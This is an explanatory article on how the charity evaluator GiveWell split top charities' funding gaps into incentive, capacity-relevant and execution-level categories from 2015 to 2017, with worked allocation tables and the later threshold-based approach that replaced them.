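# GiveWell's execution levels and capacity-relevant funding gaps

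## Why GiveWell divided funding gaps, and what each category meant

GiveWell is an American charity evaluator. It publishes a short list of "top charities", which work mostly on health and poverty in low-income countries, and advises donors on how to divide their money among them. In 2015 it began to split each charity's funding gap (the difference between the money a charity could use well and the money it has or expects to receive) into parts and rank the parts instead of whole charities. It advised donors to fill the highest-ranked parts first, whichever charity they belonged to. For the first two years it sorted the parts into incentive funding, capacity-relevant funding, and Execution Levels 1, 2 and 3.

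GiveWell introduced these categories on 18 November 2015, in *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015*, and used them again in November 2016, in *Our updated top charities for giving season 2016*. On 27 November 2017, in *Our top charities for giving season 2017*, it dropped capacity-relevant funding and the execution levels because it no longer expected to give any charity so much that something other than money would limit the charity's work. It kept the incentive grants and continued to rank funding gaps.

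### What the next dollar does

A charity's past cost per life saved is an average over money already spent. A new donation adds to that money and may achieve something quite different. In *The question of "room for more funding"*, GiveWell uses that phrase for the question of what an additional donation to a charity results in.

More money does not automatically expand a program that depends on skilled staff, political support or a supply of people who need it. GiveWell's usual example was Smile Train, a surgery charity which it believed was short of surgeons rather than money. It reached a similar conclusion about the relief effort after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, where the government could already pay for the best response possible. GiveWell was less sure about the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, where the needs were dire but many of the worst obstacles were logistical.

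Earmarking a gift does not solve this problem. Suppose a charity plans to spend $1 million of its unrestricted money on deworming, and a donor gives it $200,000 restricted to deworming. The charity can then move $200,000 of its own money to another use. Its deworming budget stays at $1 million, and the gift has in effect funded the other use.

*Room for more funding*, a reference page on the EA Forum, explains the idea through diminishing returns. The Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find the ways of doing the most good through evidence and argument. If each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, past averages overstate what new money will do. A charity has run out of room when its returns are falling steeply, but what counts as steep is a matter of definition, so the size of a funding gap depends on the threshold someone chooses.

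### GiveWell's practice before 2015

GiveWell's early grant application asked charities what a significant increase in funding would let them do. The answers were not much help because, as GiveWell recalled in *Some simple ways to check "room for more funding"*, charities tended to tell funders what they thought funders wanted to hear, and they often guessed wrong. In late 2009 GiveWell moved to scenario analysis, asking charities to set out their plans at several levels of total unrestricted funding. The model case was VillageReach, which ran a logistics project in Mozambique. According to GiveWell's *VillageReach's answer to the "room for more funding" question*, about $400,000 more would let VillageReach work in two provinces over the next year, where it could so far afford only one. Above $1.5 million, GiveWell would expect to see plans for further provinces. Above $2.5 million in the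 year, it would probably suspend its recommendation. Much of the appeal of these projections was that GiveWell could later check them against what VillageReach actually did. By 2012, in *Updated thoughts on our key criteria*, GiveWell was calling room for more funding in some ways its "primary" criterion, partly because the charities with the most convincing evidence so often had all the funders they needed.

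The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for insecticide-treated bednets, then showed how hard the question could be even for a charity GiveWell admired. AMF had been GiveWell's first choice since late 2011, and the recommendation had brought in $10.6 million by November 2013, most of which AMF had not yet committed. The recommendation had contributed to the delay by bringing in so much money. AMF's largest distribution had been 270,000 nets, with a nonprofit partner. It now had enough money for about 4 million, so it had to negotiate directly with governments, some of which could turn to bigger funders with lighter reporting requirements. In *Change in Against Malaria Foundation recommendation status*, GiveWell announced that it would not recommend more donations until AMF committed most of the money it had.

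That decision suggests that the value of extra money to a charity can fall and then rise again, rather than steadily diminishing. GiveWell thought that more donations on the scale it could send would make AMF's position worse, because AMF would have more deals to find and no more leverage in finding them. But $30–40 million might have improved it, because AMF could then have paid for an entire country's distribution. AMF disagreed with significant parts of GiveWell's analysis. It replied that it could hand out every net it could buy if it accepted high rates of theft, and that it was waiting because it was unwilling to do so. Giving What We Can's *Why we continue to recommend the Against Malaria Foundation* (2013) defended keeping AMF on that organisation's own list of recommended charities, but added that the two evaluators disagreed less than it might appear.

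During 2014 AMF committed about $8.4 million to distributions in Malawi and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and in December GiveWell put it back on the list, in *Our updated top charities*. For that round GiveWell gave each charity a target and a "total max", the amount beyond which it expected returns to diminish sharply. These two figures left out some of the detail GiveWell had. For example, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which supports government deworming programs, had described about $3.8 million of work it was highly likely to do if it had the money, and perhaps $4.5 million more that was speculative. GiveWell combined these into a single target of $6.8 million, after some adjustment for other donors' plans. A year later, GiveWell's execution levels separated likely from speculative uses in a similar way.

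### The situation in November 2015

In 2014 a rough figure for funding gaps did little harm. The top charities other than GiveDirectly had a combined gap of about $18 million, and GiveWell expected its donors to fill the most critical parts, so the order in which they filled them hardly mattered. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to very poor households, could use far more than the others. A year later the same three charities (AMF, SCI and the Deworm the World Initiative, another deworming charity) could together use more than $100 million. Donors were not going to cover all of that, so someone had to choose which gaps to fill first.

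The largest donor, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures, told GiveWell in late 2014 that it was interested in giving significantly more, and asked whether grants could speed up the top charities' growth as organisations. GiveWell's *Good Ventures' $25 million grant to GiveDirectly* describes the first result, in August 2015. By November, according to GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), the foundation could have given the top charities anything from nothing to over $100 million, and it wanted GiveWell to recommend how much to give and how to divide it.

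A single funding-gap figure for each charity was poor guidance. It combined what the charity would spend in the next twelve months, what it needed in hand to avoid slowing down, and what would be especially important for its growth. It also hid a point GiveWell now stressed, that a charity's first million dollars may achieve something very different from its twentieth million. If Charity A does more good per dollar than Charity B, A should come first when both are equally likely to need the money. But money that B will probably need this year may well deserve priority over money that A probably won't need.

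### Capacity-relevant funding

GiveWell called funding "capacity-relevant" if it would be especially important to a charity's development, beyond the work it paid for directly. GiveWell described three kinds. The first is spent explicitly on growth, for example on the wages of fundraising staff. The second lets a charity enter places where it has never worked, so that the charity and its donors find out whether it can operate there. The third prevents a painful contraction that would damage the charity's later growth and fundraising.

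GiveDirectly had an example of each kind. It planned to spend $6–9 million of its August 2015 grant on a marketing team that would look for donors outside GiveWell's audience, and part of the rest on joint projects with aid agencies and governments. Its example of entering a new place was Uganda. Kenya, where GiveDirectly had done most of its work, had a ubiquitous mobile payment service that made it easy to send people money. Uganda had nothing as well developed, so it was a better test of how the model would do elsewhere. Working there was also a hedge in case GiveDirectly ever lost permission to work in Kenya. The third kind of funding would keep the Kenyan operation from shrinking too far. GiveWell guessed that GiveDirectly could shrink to half its size there and grow back as fast as it had grown before, so GiveWell counted only about half of the Kenyan budget as capacity-relevant.

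For AMF and Deworm the World, capacity-relevant funding was money that would let them expand into new countries. Both had worked in very few. If they did well in more countries, GiveWell and other donors would be more willing to trust them with larger sums.

GiveWell ranked capacity-relevant funding highly because it could change what there would be to fund in later years. It acknowledged that the boundary was blurred, since nearly all funding has some effect on an organisation's development. The label also depended as much on what GiveWell could find out as on the charity itself. GiveWell classed none of SCI's gap as capacity-relevant because it had little idea how SCI would spend the money and did not expect to understand it afterwards either. SCI might have grown a good deal on that money without GiveWell being able to tell.

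In 2016 GiveWell moved the definition further in this direction, so that capacity-relevant funding meant money that could create a significantly better giving opportunity in the future. It found only one case, the first $2 million for the deworming work of Sightsavers, a large charity that mainly works to prevent blindness. The money would mainly help GiveWell learn about Sightsavers, because results from a few programs would greatly expand the evidence about its deworming work. Those results might lead GiveWell to support the work on a much larger scale.

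### Incentive funding

Incentive funding was meant to give existing charities, and people thinking of founding one, a reason to try to meet GiveWell's criteria. GiveWell wanted every top charity to get at least $1 million as a result of being one, regardless of how much it needed or how low its other gaps ranked. A review takes a charity a lot of time, so if all the money went to the top-ranked charity, the others might stop going through reviews, and GiveWell would have fewer charities to choose from.

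In 2014, before it used the label, GiveWell already wanted each top charity to receive a substantial amount, both to reward it for taking part and because a charity with money to spend continues to produce a track record to examine. In 2015 GiveWell set a specific amount for these annual grants and ranked them in priority against other funding gaps. It raised the amount to $2.5 million in 2016. "Standout" charities, which GiveWell thought promising but did not rate as highly, were to receive $250,000 each in both years.

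### Execution Levels 1, 2 and 3

The remaining money was execution funding, which lets a charity do more of its core program and has no substantial benefit beyond the good that program does. GiveWell divided it by how likely the charity was to be "bottlenecked" by funding, meaning that a lack of money would keep it from carrying out its core program to the fullest extent. A charity can also be held up by a lack of staff or by a government that won't sign an agreement, but donations don't remove those bottlenecks.

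Under GiveWell's 2015 definitions, a charity with less than the Level 1 amount is more likely than not to be bottlenecked by funding in the coming year. With the Level 2 amount, it has about an 80% chance of avoiding a bottleneck, and with the Level 3 amount, about 95%. In 2016, GiveWell restated these thresholds as a 50%, 20% and 5% chance of being bottlenecked.

A little notation makes it easier to see what this implies for a donation. Let N be the extra money that a charity could use in the year, beyond what it has or expects. Nobody knows N in advance, so it has a probability distribution. A charity that receives x in extra money is short of funds exactly when N is greater than x. The three levels therefore end at the amounts x₁, x₂ and x₃ for which

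P(N > x₁) = 50%, P(N > x₂) = 20%, P(N > x₃) = 5%.

In other words, x₁ is the median of N, x₂ is its 80th percentile and x₃ is its 95th. GiveWell used "level" both for these totals and for the amounts between them. The totals count from the first extra dollar, so they include any incentive or capacity-relevant money that comes first.

| Slice of money | Chance that the charity needs a given dollar in it |
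|---|---|
| Level 1 (up to x₁) | 50% or more |
| Level 2 (x₁ to x₂) | 20% to 50% |
| Level 3 (x₂ to x₃) | 5% to 20% |
| Beyond Level 3 | under 5% |

A hypothetical charity has levels that end at $10 million, $16 million and $20 million. The dollar that brings its total to $12 million is useful this year only if N is above $12 million, which has a 20% to 50% chance. Every other dollar in Level 2 also has a 20% to 50% chance of being useful this year, so on average the charity would use between $1.2 million and $3 million of the level's $6 million during the year.

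A charity that does not need all the money this year can usually keep the rest for the next. GiveWell thought the likely worst case for its large 2015 recommendation to AMF was that AMF would spend the money slowly or return it. The percentages measure the chance that a dollar is needed soon. If it isn't, the loss is mostly delay, plus whatever good the money could have done elsewhere in the meantime. The percentages don't measure how much good the charity does with each dollar it uses, so GiveWell had to consider that separately when it ranked the gaps.

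The categories sometimes overlapped, because the execution levels concerned whether a charity would use the money, while capacity-relevance concerned what the money would do if used. In 2015, for example, Deworm the World probably would not need a sum of $3.2 million, but if it did, the money would have a considerable effect on its growth. GiveWell classified this amount as "Execution Level 2 / possibly capacity-relevant" and treated it as about as valuable as Level 1 funding.

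The published definitions left the time period unclear. A reader named Jonas, commenting on the 2016 recommendations, pointed out that every charity runs short of money eventually, so a 50% chance of a bottleneck means little without a time period. Natalie Crispin of GiveWell replied on 1 February 2017 that the period was the next year, generally the calendar year, though it could shift with a charity's budget cycle. She added that a charity also counted as bottlenecked if it could not proceed with plans for future years because it lacked the money or did not expect to have it.

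That second part makes N considerably larger than a year's spending. In late 2015 AMF was negotiating five deals, worth $70.4 million, that it could pursue only while it held the funds to honour them. Under Crispin's definition, the full sum therefore counted as a need for the coming year, although AMF would pay out very little of it that year and nets often reached households two years after AMF received the money.

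## How GiveWell estimated, ranked and filled the gaps

### Building the 2015 estimates

For each charity, GiveWell added up the cost of the work the charity could do, then subtracted the money the charity held or expected from donors GiveWell did not influence. The quality of the information behind these sums varied a lot.

AMF's list was the most concrete. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation (AMF)* (2015), a review of the charity, lists the five deals that made up its $70.4 million. It identifies the countries by code letters because AMF preferred not to name them before they signed. The deals ranged from $6 million for 2 million nets in "Country C" to $37.5 million for 15 million nets in "Country Z". AMF held $18.5 million and expected another $1.6 million, for a total of $20.1 million, which left a gap of $50.3 million. The $20.1 million would cover two of the deals and part of an $8.2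 million distribution in "Country K", which would be AMF's fifth country. GiveWell classed the missing $6.5 million for Country K as capacity-relevant and the other $43.8 million of the gap as Level 1.

Country Z made up three-quarters of the $50.3 million. GiveWell counted the full sum, although it doubted that all of AMF's discussions would succeed. It had less information for the higher levels. AMF had named three further distributions, which would cost $47.9 million, and GiveWell put half of that sum in Level 2 and half in Level 3. GiveWell called its probability judgements "rough and largely based on intuitions", so the 20% and 5% thresholds were less exact than they look.

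GiveWell based its estimate for Deworm the World on the cost of working in two countries the charity might enter. A three-year program in the Pakistani province of Punjab would cost $5.25 million, and three years in another country, modeled on Nepal, would cost $6 million. Deworm the World had about $3.6 million towards the total of $11.25 million, which left a capacity-relevant gap of $7.6 million. Its parent organization, Evidence Action, expected about $2.5 million in unrestricted money and had not yet decided how to divide it. GiveWell assumed that half would go to deworming and included that half in the $3.6 million. But a large gift to Deworm the World might lead Evidence Action to spend that half on its other programs, such as water dispensers, which GiveWell considered substantially less cost-effective.

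GiveWell assumed that GiveDirectly could double its spending in Kenya to $33 million a year and reach $12.1 million in Uganda. GiveDirectly had $10.6 million available, leaving a gap of $34.5 million. GiveWell counted all the Ugandan spending and half of the existing Kenyan budget, a total of $20.35 million, as important to GiveDirectly's development. It then subtracted all $10.6 million from that total, as if GiveDirectly would spend its own money there first. That left about $9.8 million, which GiveWell divided into $1 million of incentive funding and $8.8 million of capacity-relevant funding. It classified the other $24.8 million as Level 1.

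SCI wanted $9.5 million for the year from April 2016. GiveWell guessed that SCI would already have $1.5 million, and another funder had just promised $2 million a year for deworming in Ethiopia. That left a need of about $5.9 million. GiveWell classed the first $1 million as incentive funding, the rest as Level 1, and none as capacity-relevant.

### Dividing $44.4 million

The four charities' gaps came to $227.5 million. GiveWell cut them into sixteen pieces and gave each a priority, allowing ties.

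| Priority | Gaps, in millions of dollars | Recommended to Good Ventures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deworm the World capacity-relevant 7.6; AMF capacity-relevant 6.5; GiveDirectly incentive 1.0; SCI incentive 1.0 | 16.1 (all) |
| 2 | GiveDirectly capacity-relevant 8.8; Deworm the World Level 2 / possibly capacity-relevant 3.2; AMF Level 1 43.8 | 28.3 |
| 3 | SCI Level 1 4.9; AMF Level 2 24.0 | 0 |
| 4 | Deworm the World Level 3 8.2; AMF Level 3 24.0; SCI Level 2 11.6 | 0 |
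| 5 | GiveDirectly Level 1 24.8; SCI Level 3 8.8 | 0 |
| 6 | GiveDirectly Level 2 20.9 | 0 |
| 7 | GiveDirectly Level 3 28.6 | 0 |

GiveWell's rule was to recommend that Good Ventures give the larger of two amounts. The first was the $24.9 million needed to fill every incentive and capacity-relevant gap. The second was half the money needed for all the gaps that were well above the standard of cash transfers and suited individual donors. GiveWell drew that line halfway through AMF's Level 2 gap. The gaps above it totaled $88.8 million, which made the second amount $44.4 million.

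GiveWell then worked down the table. Priority 1 took $16.1 million and left $28.3 million for the three gaps tied at priority 2, which needed $55.8 million. For ties, GiveWell's rule was to give each gap the same number of dollars until one was full, and then to repeat this with the others:

1. Each of the three gaps receives $3.2 million. Deworm the World's gap is now full, and $18.7 million remains.
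2. GiveDirectly and AMF each receive another $5.6 million. GiveDirectly's gap is full at $8.8 million, and $7.5 million remains.
3. AMF receives the last $7.5 million, which brings its share to $16.3 million.

The rule favours charities with small gaps. If GiveWell had divided the $28.3 million in proportion to the size of the gaps, AMF would have received about $22.2 million, GiveDirectly $4.5 million and Deworm the World $1.6 million. Giving equal dollars instead filled the two smaller gaps and left more than half of AMF's unfilled. With the priority 1 money added, the totals are $22.8 million for AMF, $10.8 million for Deworm the World, $9.8 million for GiveDirectly and $1 million for SCI. Good Ventures (2015) announced grants of exactly these amounts.

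GiveWell based its advice to individual donors on the gaps left after Good Ventures' grants. AMF still needed $27.5 million to fill its Level 1 gap, and GiveWell expected other donors to give about $15 million by the end of January 2016. Since that would not fill the gap, GiveWell advised individual donors to give to AMF. It ranked the other charities by each one's most valuable remaining gap, which put SCI second, Deworm the World third and GiveDirectly last. GiveWell rated a dollar spent on Deworm the World's programs as highly as one spent on AMF's and above one spent on SCI's, but ranked Deworm the World third because Good Ventures had already funded its most valuable gaps.

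### A check on the ranking

GiveWell listed the factors it considered in setting the priorities, mainly the good each program did per dollar, the quality of the charity and the chance that the charity would need the money, but it published no formula. A simple calculation, not GiveWell's own, comes close to its order. It multiplies GiveWell's 2015 estimate of each program's value, with cash transfers as 1, by the chance that the charity would need a dollar at that level in the coming year.

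| Gap | Value × chance of need | Product | GiveWell's priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMF Level 1 | 10 × 50–100% | 5–10 | 2 |
| SCI Level 1 | 5 × 50–100% | 2.5–5 | 3 |
| AMF Level 2 | 10 × 20–50% | 2–5 | 3 |
| SCI Level 2 | 5 × 20–50% | 1–2.5 | 4 |
| AMF and Deworm the World Level 3 | 10 × 5–20% | 0.5–2 | 4 |
| GiveDirectly Level 1 | 1 × 50–100% | 0.5–1 | 5 |
| SCI Level 3 | 5 × 5–20% | 0.25–1 | 5 |
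| GiveDirectly Level 2 | 1 × 20–50% | 0.2–0.5 | 6 |
| GiveDirectly Level 3 | 1 × 5–20% | 0.05–0.2 | 7 |

The ranges overlap, but their midpoints are in the same order as GiveWell's ranking. The product also accounts for the tie between AMF's Level 2 gap and SCI's Level 1 gap, because AMF's program was worth twice as much per dollar but AMF was about half as likely to need the money.

The calculation does not reproduce the rankings of gaps that GiveWell thought important to a charity's growth. Deworm the World's Level 2 gap has a product of 2–5, which would put it at priority 3, but GiveWell placed it at 2 because the money might have capacity-relevant effects. GiveDirectly's capacity-relevant gap has a product of at most 1, but GiveWell tied it with AMF's Level 1 gap, which has a product of 5–10. Taken literally, the tie means that helping GiveDirectly develop was worth at least several times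 as much as the cash transfers the same money paid for. GiveWell published no estimate of that benefit, so the ranking of capacity-relevant gaps, the most valuable category in its system, depended most on judgement.

The product also treats money that a charity doesn't need this year as worthless, although the charity can usually spend it later. Suppose that late money keeps a fraction r of its value. If v is the program's value and p is the chance that the charity needs the dollar this year, a dollar is worth

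v × [p + (1 − p) × r].

With the midpoints of the ranges, p is 12.5% for AMF's Level 3 gap and 75% for SCI's Level 1 gap. The two gaps are equally valuable when r is one-third. If late money keeps more than a third of its value, AMF's gap should rank above SCI's, but GiveWell ranked it below. Some discount is reasonable, but two-thirds seems high for what may be a delay of a year or two.

### What followed the 2015 grants

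The capacity-relevant grants were supposed to help charities enter new countries, and by this measure AMF did well. As of November 2015, it had signed no agreements that year for near-term distributions, and GiveWell had called its own large recommendation for AMF a risky bet. In early 2016, according to GiveWell's *Mid-year update to top charity recommendations* (2016), AMF agreed to fund two large distributions, worth $37 million, in countries where it had never worked. By November 2016, GiveWell reported, AMF had completed a distribution in Ghana and committed to three more countries. One agreement, for $28 million in Uganda, was by far its largest yet.

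The money probably helped, but AMF had also begun to pay for some costs besides the nets, especially the surveys that check whether people use them, and GiveWell thought this might have made agreements easier to reach. The new deals showed that AMF could negotiate with more governments, but not yet that the nets would reach people and stay in use. GiveWell was becoming less confident in AMF's evidence on that point. In Malawi, staff had hand-picked the villages to survey instead of choosing them at random, and around 40–50% of the data in the first two surveys from the Democratic Republic of Congo was internally inconsistent.

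Deworm the World moved more slowly. It paid for a survey of worm infections in Pakistan, which was needed before treatment could begin, but a year after the grant it had not entered any country where it didn't already expect to work. It had expanded into Nigeria and Ethiopia, but GiveWell had said in 2015 that the charity could do this with money it already had or expected. In mid-2016 Deworm the World told GiveWell that it did not expect a lack of funds to delay any work before November. GiveWell's *Deworm the World Initiative, Led by Evidence Action* (2017) puts the charity's money on hand at about $8.9 million, not much less than the $10.8 million Good Ventures had given it.

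GiveDirectly was delivering cash at a rate of $21 million a year in early 2016 and expected to reach $50 million a year by the end of the year. Its income for ordinary cash transfers did not keep up, partly because some donors preferred its new basic income experiment. In November 2016 GiveWell expected GiveDirectly to shrink somewhat in 2017, and by the following spring GiveDirectly had laid off some field staff. The 2015 grant was meant partly to prevent a harmful contraction. GiveWell said at the time that it expected to keep treating about $8.25 million a year in Kenya as capacity-relevant, but in 2016 it classed none of GiveDirectly's gap that way.

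The estimates also changed a great deal. In November 2015, AMF's gap through Level 3 was $98.2 million. In mid-2016 it was $29.1 million. A reader, Vipul Naik, asked why the gaps had fallen, and Crispin replied that the definition of the levels was the same. GiveWell was now looking mainly at needs before its next update in November, and further research had lowered its estimate of the worldwide shortage of nets. Yet that November it thought AMF could use or commit as much as $200 million in the next year. This time it had started from an estimate that Africa would be short of $125 million worth of nets a year, not from a list of AMF's deals. GiveWell also overestimated SCI's gap by $1.5 million, about a quarter of the need it had calculated for the coming year, because SCI had underreported its expected income for 2016.

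### The 2016 round

In November 2016, Good Ventures' contribution no longer depended on the size of the gaps. GiveWell expected the foundation to budget $50 million for the top charities. There were now seven, including three additions: Sightsavers' deworming work; the END Fund, which makes grants to deworming programs; and Malaria Consortium's program to give young children preventive malaria drugs.

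GiveWell now estimated that nets were about 4 times as cost-effective as cash, down from 10, partly because AMF had begun to work in countries with less malaria and partly because GiveWell's moral judgements had changed. Andrew Martin of GiveWell explained in the comments that in 2015 all staff had valued preventing a young child's death at about 37 years of healthy life. By late 2016 staff members were choosing their own figures, and the average was 9. With SCI estimated at 8 times cash and Deworm the World at 10, AMF's Level 1 gap was no longer clearly better than the deworming charities' Level 2 gaps. The same multiplication gives 2–4 for AMF's Level 1 gap, 1.6–4 for SCI's Level 2 gap and 2–5 for Deworm the World's.

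GiveWell did not want to put much weight on such small differences, and it thought the value of a dollar probably fell as a gap filled. So it split some levels and ranked the parts separately.

| Gap, in order of priority | Millions of dollars | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive grants to seven top charities and six others | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| SCI, rest of Level 1 | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| AMF, first part of Level 1 | 8.5 | 34.0 |
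| END Fund, part of Level 1 | 2.5 | 36.5 |
| Sightsavers, rest of Level 1 | 0.5 | 37.0 |
| Deworm the World, rest of Level 2 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| SCI, first part of Level 2 | 4.5 | 43.5 |
| Malaria Consortium, part of Level 1 | 2.5 | 46.0 |
| AMF, further part of Level 1 | 18.6 | 64.6 |
| SCI, rest of Level 2 | 4.5 | 69.1 |

GiveWell ranked AMF's later Level 1 funding lower partly because AMF wanted to commit some of it to distributions in late 2019 and 2020, which other funders might still support. GiveWell limited the END Fund and Malaria Consortium to $5 million each, including their incentive grants, because it knew relatively little about them. The table has no separate line for the year's only capacity-relevant gap, Sightsavers' first $2 million, because the $2.5 million incentive grant covered it.

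Good Ventures' budget, plus about $1 million that GiveWell held for top charities, ran out after filling $5.1 million of AMF's $18.6 million gap. AMF still needed $13.5 million, and the next gap in the ranking was $4.5 million for SCI. GiveWell expected other donors to give $27 million by June 2017, with $9 million going to charities that donors chose themselves from its list and $18 million following its advice. The $18 million was exactly enough to fill both gaps, so GiveWell advised donors to split their giving in proportion to them, with 75% to AMF and 25% to SCI.

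GiveWell changed this advice around the start of April, when it published *Allocation of discretionary funds and new recommendation for donors* (2017). It divided $4.9 million that donors had left to its discretion. Deworm the World, whose Level 2 gap had reopened because the charity had raised less than expected, received $0.5 million, and AMF received $4.4 million. GiveWell now advised donors to give everything to AMF.

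SCI received nothing, although it could have used another $2.4 million and GiveWell estimated that its work did about twice as much good per dollar as AMF's. GiveWell was worried about how fast SCI was growing. It had expected SCI to spend about $9.6 million of its recent $16 million in the next budget year and save the rest, but SCI had allocated $14.4 million, and its budget for running programs was about to double. GiveWell feared that the programs' quality would suffer and that it might never find out, since SCI did not survey a representative portion of them. These concerns outweighed the twofold difference in estimated value, though they would not be captured by multiplying cost-effectiveness by the chance of needing money.

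Later that year Deworm the World's gap turned out to be larger than GiveWell had thought. GiveWell (2017) explained that the charity had left some staff costs off its list of possible uses for money, and that GiveWell had not noticed. GiveWell gave Deworm the World the next round of discretionary money ahead of AMF, which was still its first choice for donors. It did not expect this to change how much either charity would receive in 2017 overall, so the main downside was that AMF would have to wait.

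## Why GiveWell dropped the categories and what replaced them

### The 2017 explanation

GiveWell explained in November 2017 that it had built the framework for a time when it expected to direct more money to several charities than they could commit or spend in a year, which it no longer expected to do. It had added two top charities, for a total of nine, and most of the others could use more than before. Good Ventures planned to give $75 million, up from $50 million the year before. Even after that, GiveWell thought four of the charities could each use tens of millions more, and GiveDirectly over $100 million. It was also fairly confident there would be plenty of room for money at around six times the value of cash transfers.

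This is a good argument for dropping the execution levels. The levels helped to rank funding gaps when one charity would almost certainly need a dollar and another probably wouldn't. If every dollar under consideration has a 95% to 100% chance of being needed, the ranking depends almost entirely on cost-effectiveness. A program 12 times as cost-effective as cash transfers still ranks far above one that is 7 times as cost-effective.

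Some of the extra room may have come from GiveWell looking further ahead. The execution levels had mainly concerned the coming year, but in 2017 GiveWell described most of the gaps it ranked as needs over three years. A charity can use more money in three years than in one, so a grant of a given size is less likely to exceed the need, but the charity may take longer to spend some of it.

GiveWell did reach the limit of what one charity could use for its existing work. No Lean Season, an Evidence Action program that subsidised seasonal migration in Bangladesh, was to receive $11.5 million, enough to fill its whole funding gap there for three years. GiveWell expected it to spend any further money on different types of activities.

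The argument is weaker for capacity-relevant funding. Even if a charity is certain to use a dollar this year, that dollar may help it develop more than a dollar would help another charity develop. GiveWell still took this into account in 2017, as its ranking shows.

| Gap, in order of priority | Millions of dollars | Estimated value (cash = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive and standout grants | 23.2 | varies |
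| Deworm the World, India and Kenya | 3.0 | about 20 in Kenya, 30 or more in India |
| Helen Keller International, vitamin A in three countries | 4.7 | about 9 |
| No Lean Season, Bangladesh | 9.0 | about 5 |
| Deworm the World, Pakistan and reserves for India | 10.4 | about 7 in Pakistan |
| Malaria Consortium, preventive malaria drugs | 25.4 | about 7 |

Helen Keller International was new to the list, and GiveWell expected "learning benefits" from filling the first part of its gap, because a grant would let GiveWell follow the charity's work and review its monitoring. GiveWell had called Sightsavers' first $2 million capacity-relevant in 2016 for much the same reason. GiveWell ranked No Lean Season above Malaria Consortium, despite a lower estimate, because it saw "upside" in the chance that a successful expansion might attract attention and money to a new type of program. The reserves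 were meant to keep Deworm the World's Indian program running if other funders' restricted grants ended, which resembles the 2015 argument for preventing a harmful contraction.

GiveWell dropped the label but kept most of the reasoning. It saw upside in No Lean Season, but a year later the program was no longer a top charity.

SCI received only an incentive grant from Good Ventures, although GiveWell rated it at about 10 times cash, because GiveWell thought it could learn more from the other charities' monitoring. AMF and Malaria Consortium had similar estimates, and GiveWell chose between them mainly by how much of the worldwide need for each program was already funded, which was about 80% for nets and 35% for preventive malaria drugs. Funders tend to pay for the best places first, so GiveWell expected more of the remaining places for nets to have higher costs or less disease. This comparison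 allowed for diminishing returns across a whole program, which the execution levels had not measured.

### One large gap as the yardstick

In 2018 GiveWell recommended that Good Ventures give $64.0 million. The sum depended partly on how the Open Philanthropy Project, the grantmaker that advises Good Ventures, planned to spread its giving over time and across causes (GiveWell, 2018). Incentive grants and standout charities took $20.8 million, which left $43.2 million to divide.

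GiveWell then looked for the best funding gap it could not afford to fill completely. That gap was in Malaria Consortium's program in Nigeria, Burkina Faso and Chad, which could use about $70 million and was an estimated 8.8 times as cost-effective as giving cash. Any dollar GiveWell didn't spend elsewhere could go there, so funding another gap made sense only if it compared well with this one.

GiveWell compared funding gaps by their estimated value, the quality of each organisation, and other considerations, such as the disruption that refusing funding would cause. GiveWell (2018) listed the results for each gap, and they differed from what the value estimates alone would have produced.

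| Gap | Estimated value (cash = 1) | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deworm the World, Indian states GiveWell already supported | over 20 | Fund all $2.9 million because of the high estimate |
| Deworm the World, Indian states other funders had supported | over 20 | Refuse $4.8 million, to avoid encouraging funders to leave |
| Deworm the World, global team in 2021 | 17.8 | Refuse $1.3 million because the need was uncertain |
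| Sightsavers, three regions of Cameroon | 15.4 | Refuse $1.8 million because Sightsavers gave it low priority |
| Deworm the World, Nigeria and Pakistan | 4.7–7.0 | Fund two years, not three, because closing programs is costly |
| Sightsavers, Guinea-Bissau | 2.4 | Fund all $0.7 million because Sightsavers gave it high priority |

After GiveWell stopped publishing probabilities, it still followed the reasoning behind the execution levels and held back money that a charity might not need. For example, it paid for Deworm the World's global team only until 2020, because it did not know whether it would still support the programs in Nigeria and Pakistan in 2021. If GiveWell ended that support, the charity would need fewer central staff.

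GiveWell normally funded programs for three years, because charities had told it that secure funding was valuable. It refused Deworm the World's request for $12.2 million in extra reserves because it had not yet worked out how valuable they would be. But it generally let charities decide how to spend a grant, and Deworm the World had said it would rather build reserves than extend its Kenyan funding to 2021, so some of the money might have gone into reserves anyway.

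The benchmark worked only if Malaria Consortium's 70-millionth dollar did nearly as much good as its first. GiveWell had no model of diminishing returns that it trusted, but it expected returns to fall only a little because it was funding less than half of the gap.

The next year's list had two more cases in which the likelihood that a charity would use the money outweighed the cost-effectiveness estimate. *Top Charities' Room for More Funding* (2019) estimated both AMF's work in its current countries and its possible work in new ones at 17 times cash. GiveWell put the first among its highest priorities and the second lower down, noting that AMF had not yet identified the new countries. It estimated Deworm the World's work in India at 100 times cash, but gave low priority to a further $1.7 million for it because the charity already had enough in reserve for three years, so more money would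 not affect its plans in the next year.

A charity could also still run out of room for more funding. In 2017 GiveWell had thought SCI could use tens of millions of dollars, but in November 2019 it could not identify a funding gap there. GiveWell was waiting to see what a British government grant would cover.

### A threshold for every grant

By 2021 GiveWell was making more grants to specific programs, including some outside its list of top charities. GiveWell (2021) defined its room for more funding as the total size of the opportunities it had found that met a minimum level of cost-effectiveness. In its example, two malaria grants of $5 million each are 8 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, and a $20 million cash program is the baseline, at 1 times. The room for more funding is then $10 million if the threshold is 8 times cash and $30 million if it is 1.

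If S(b) is the total cost of the opportunities worth at least b times the benchmark, and M is the money available, GiveWell wants a threshold b for which

S(b) ≈ M.

When M rises, b has to fall, unless GiveWell finds more good opportunities or saves some of the money.

In 2021, GiveWell forecast that it would have $560 million and find uses for $450 million, so it planned to roll over about $110 million into 2022. It allowed up to $100 million for grants 5 to 8 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, but did not want to lower the threshold further. It thought that what it could find was limited more by a shortage of researchers than by a shortage of good programs. If GiveWell could find a program 8 times as cost-effective as cash within a year, waiting would be better than spending at 5 times unless the delay reduced the money's value by more than three-eighths.

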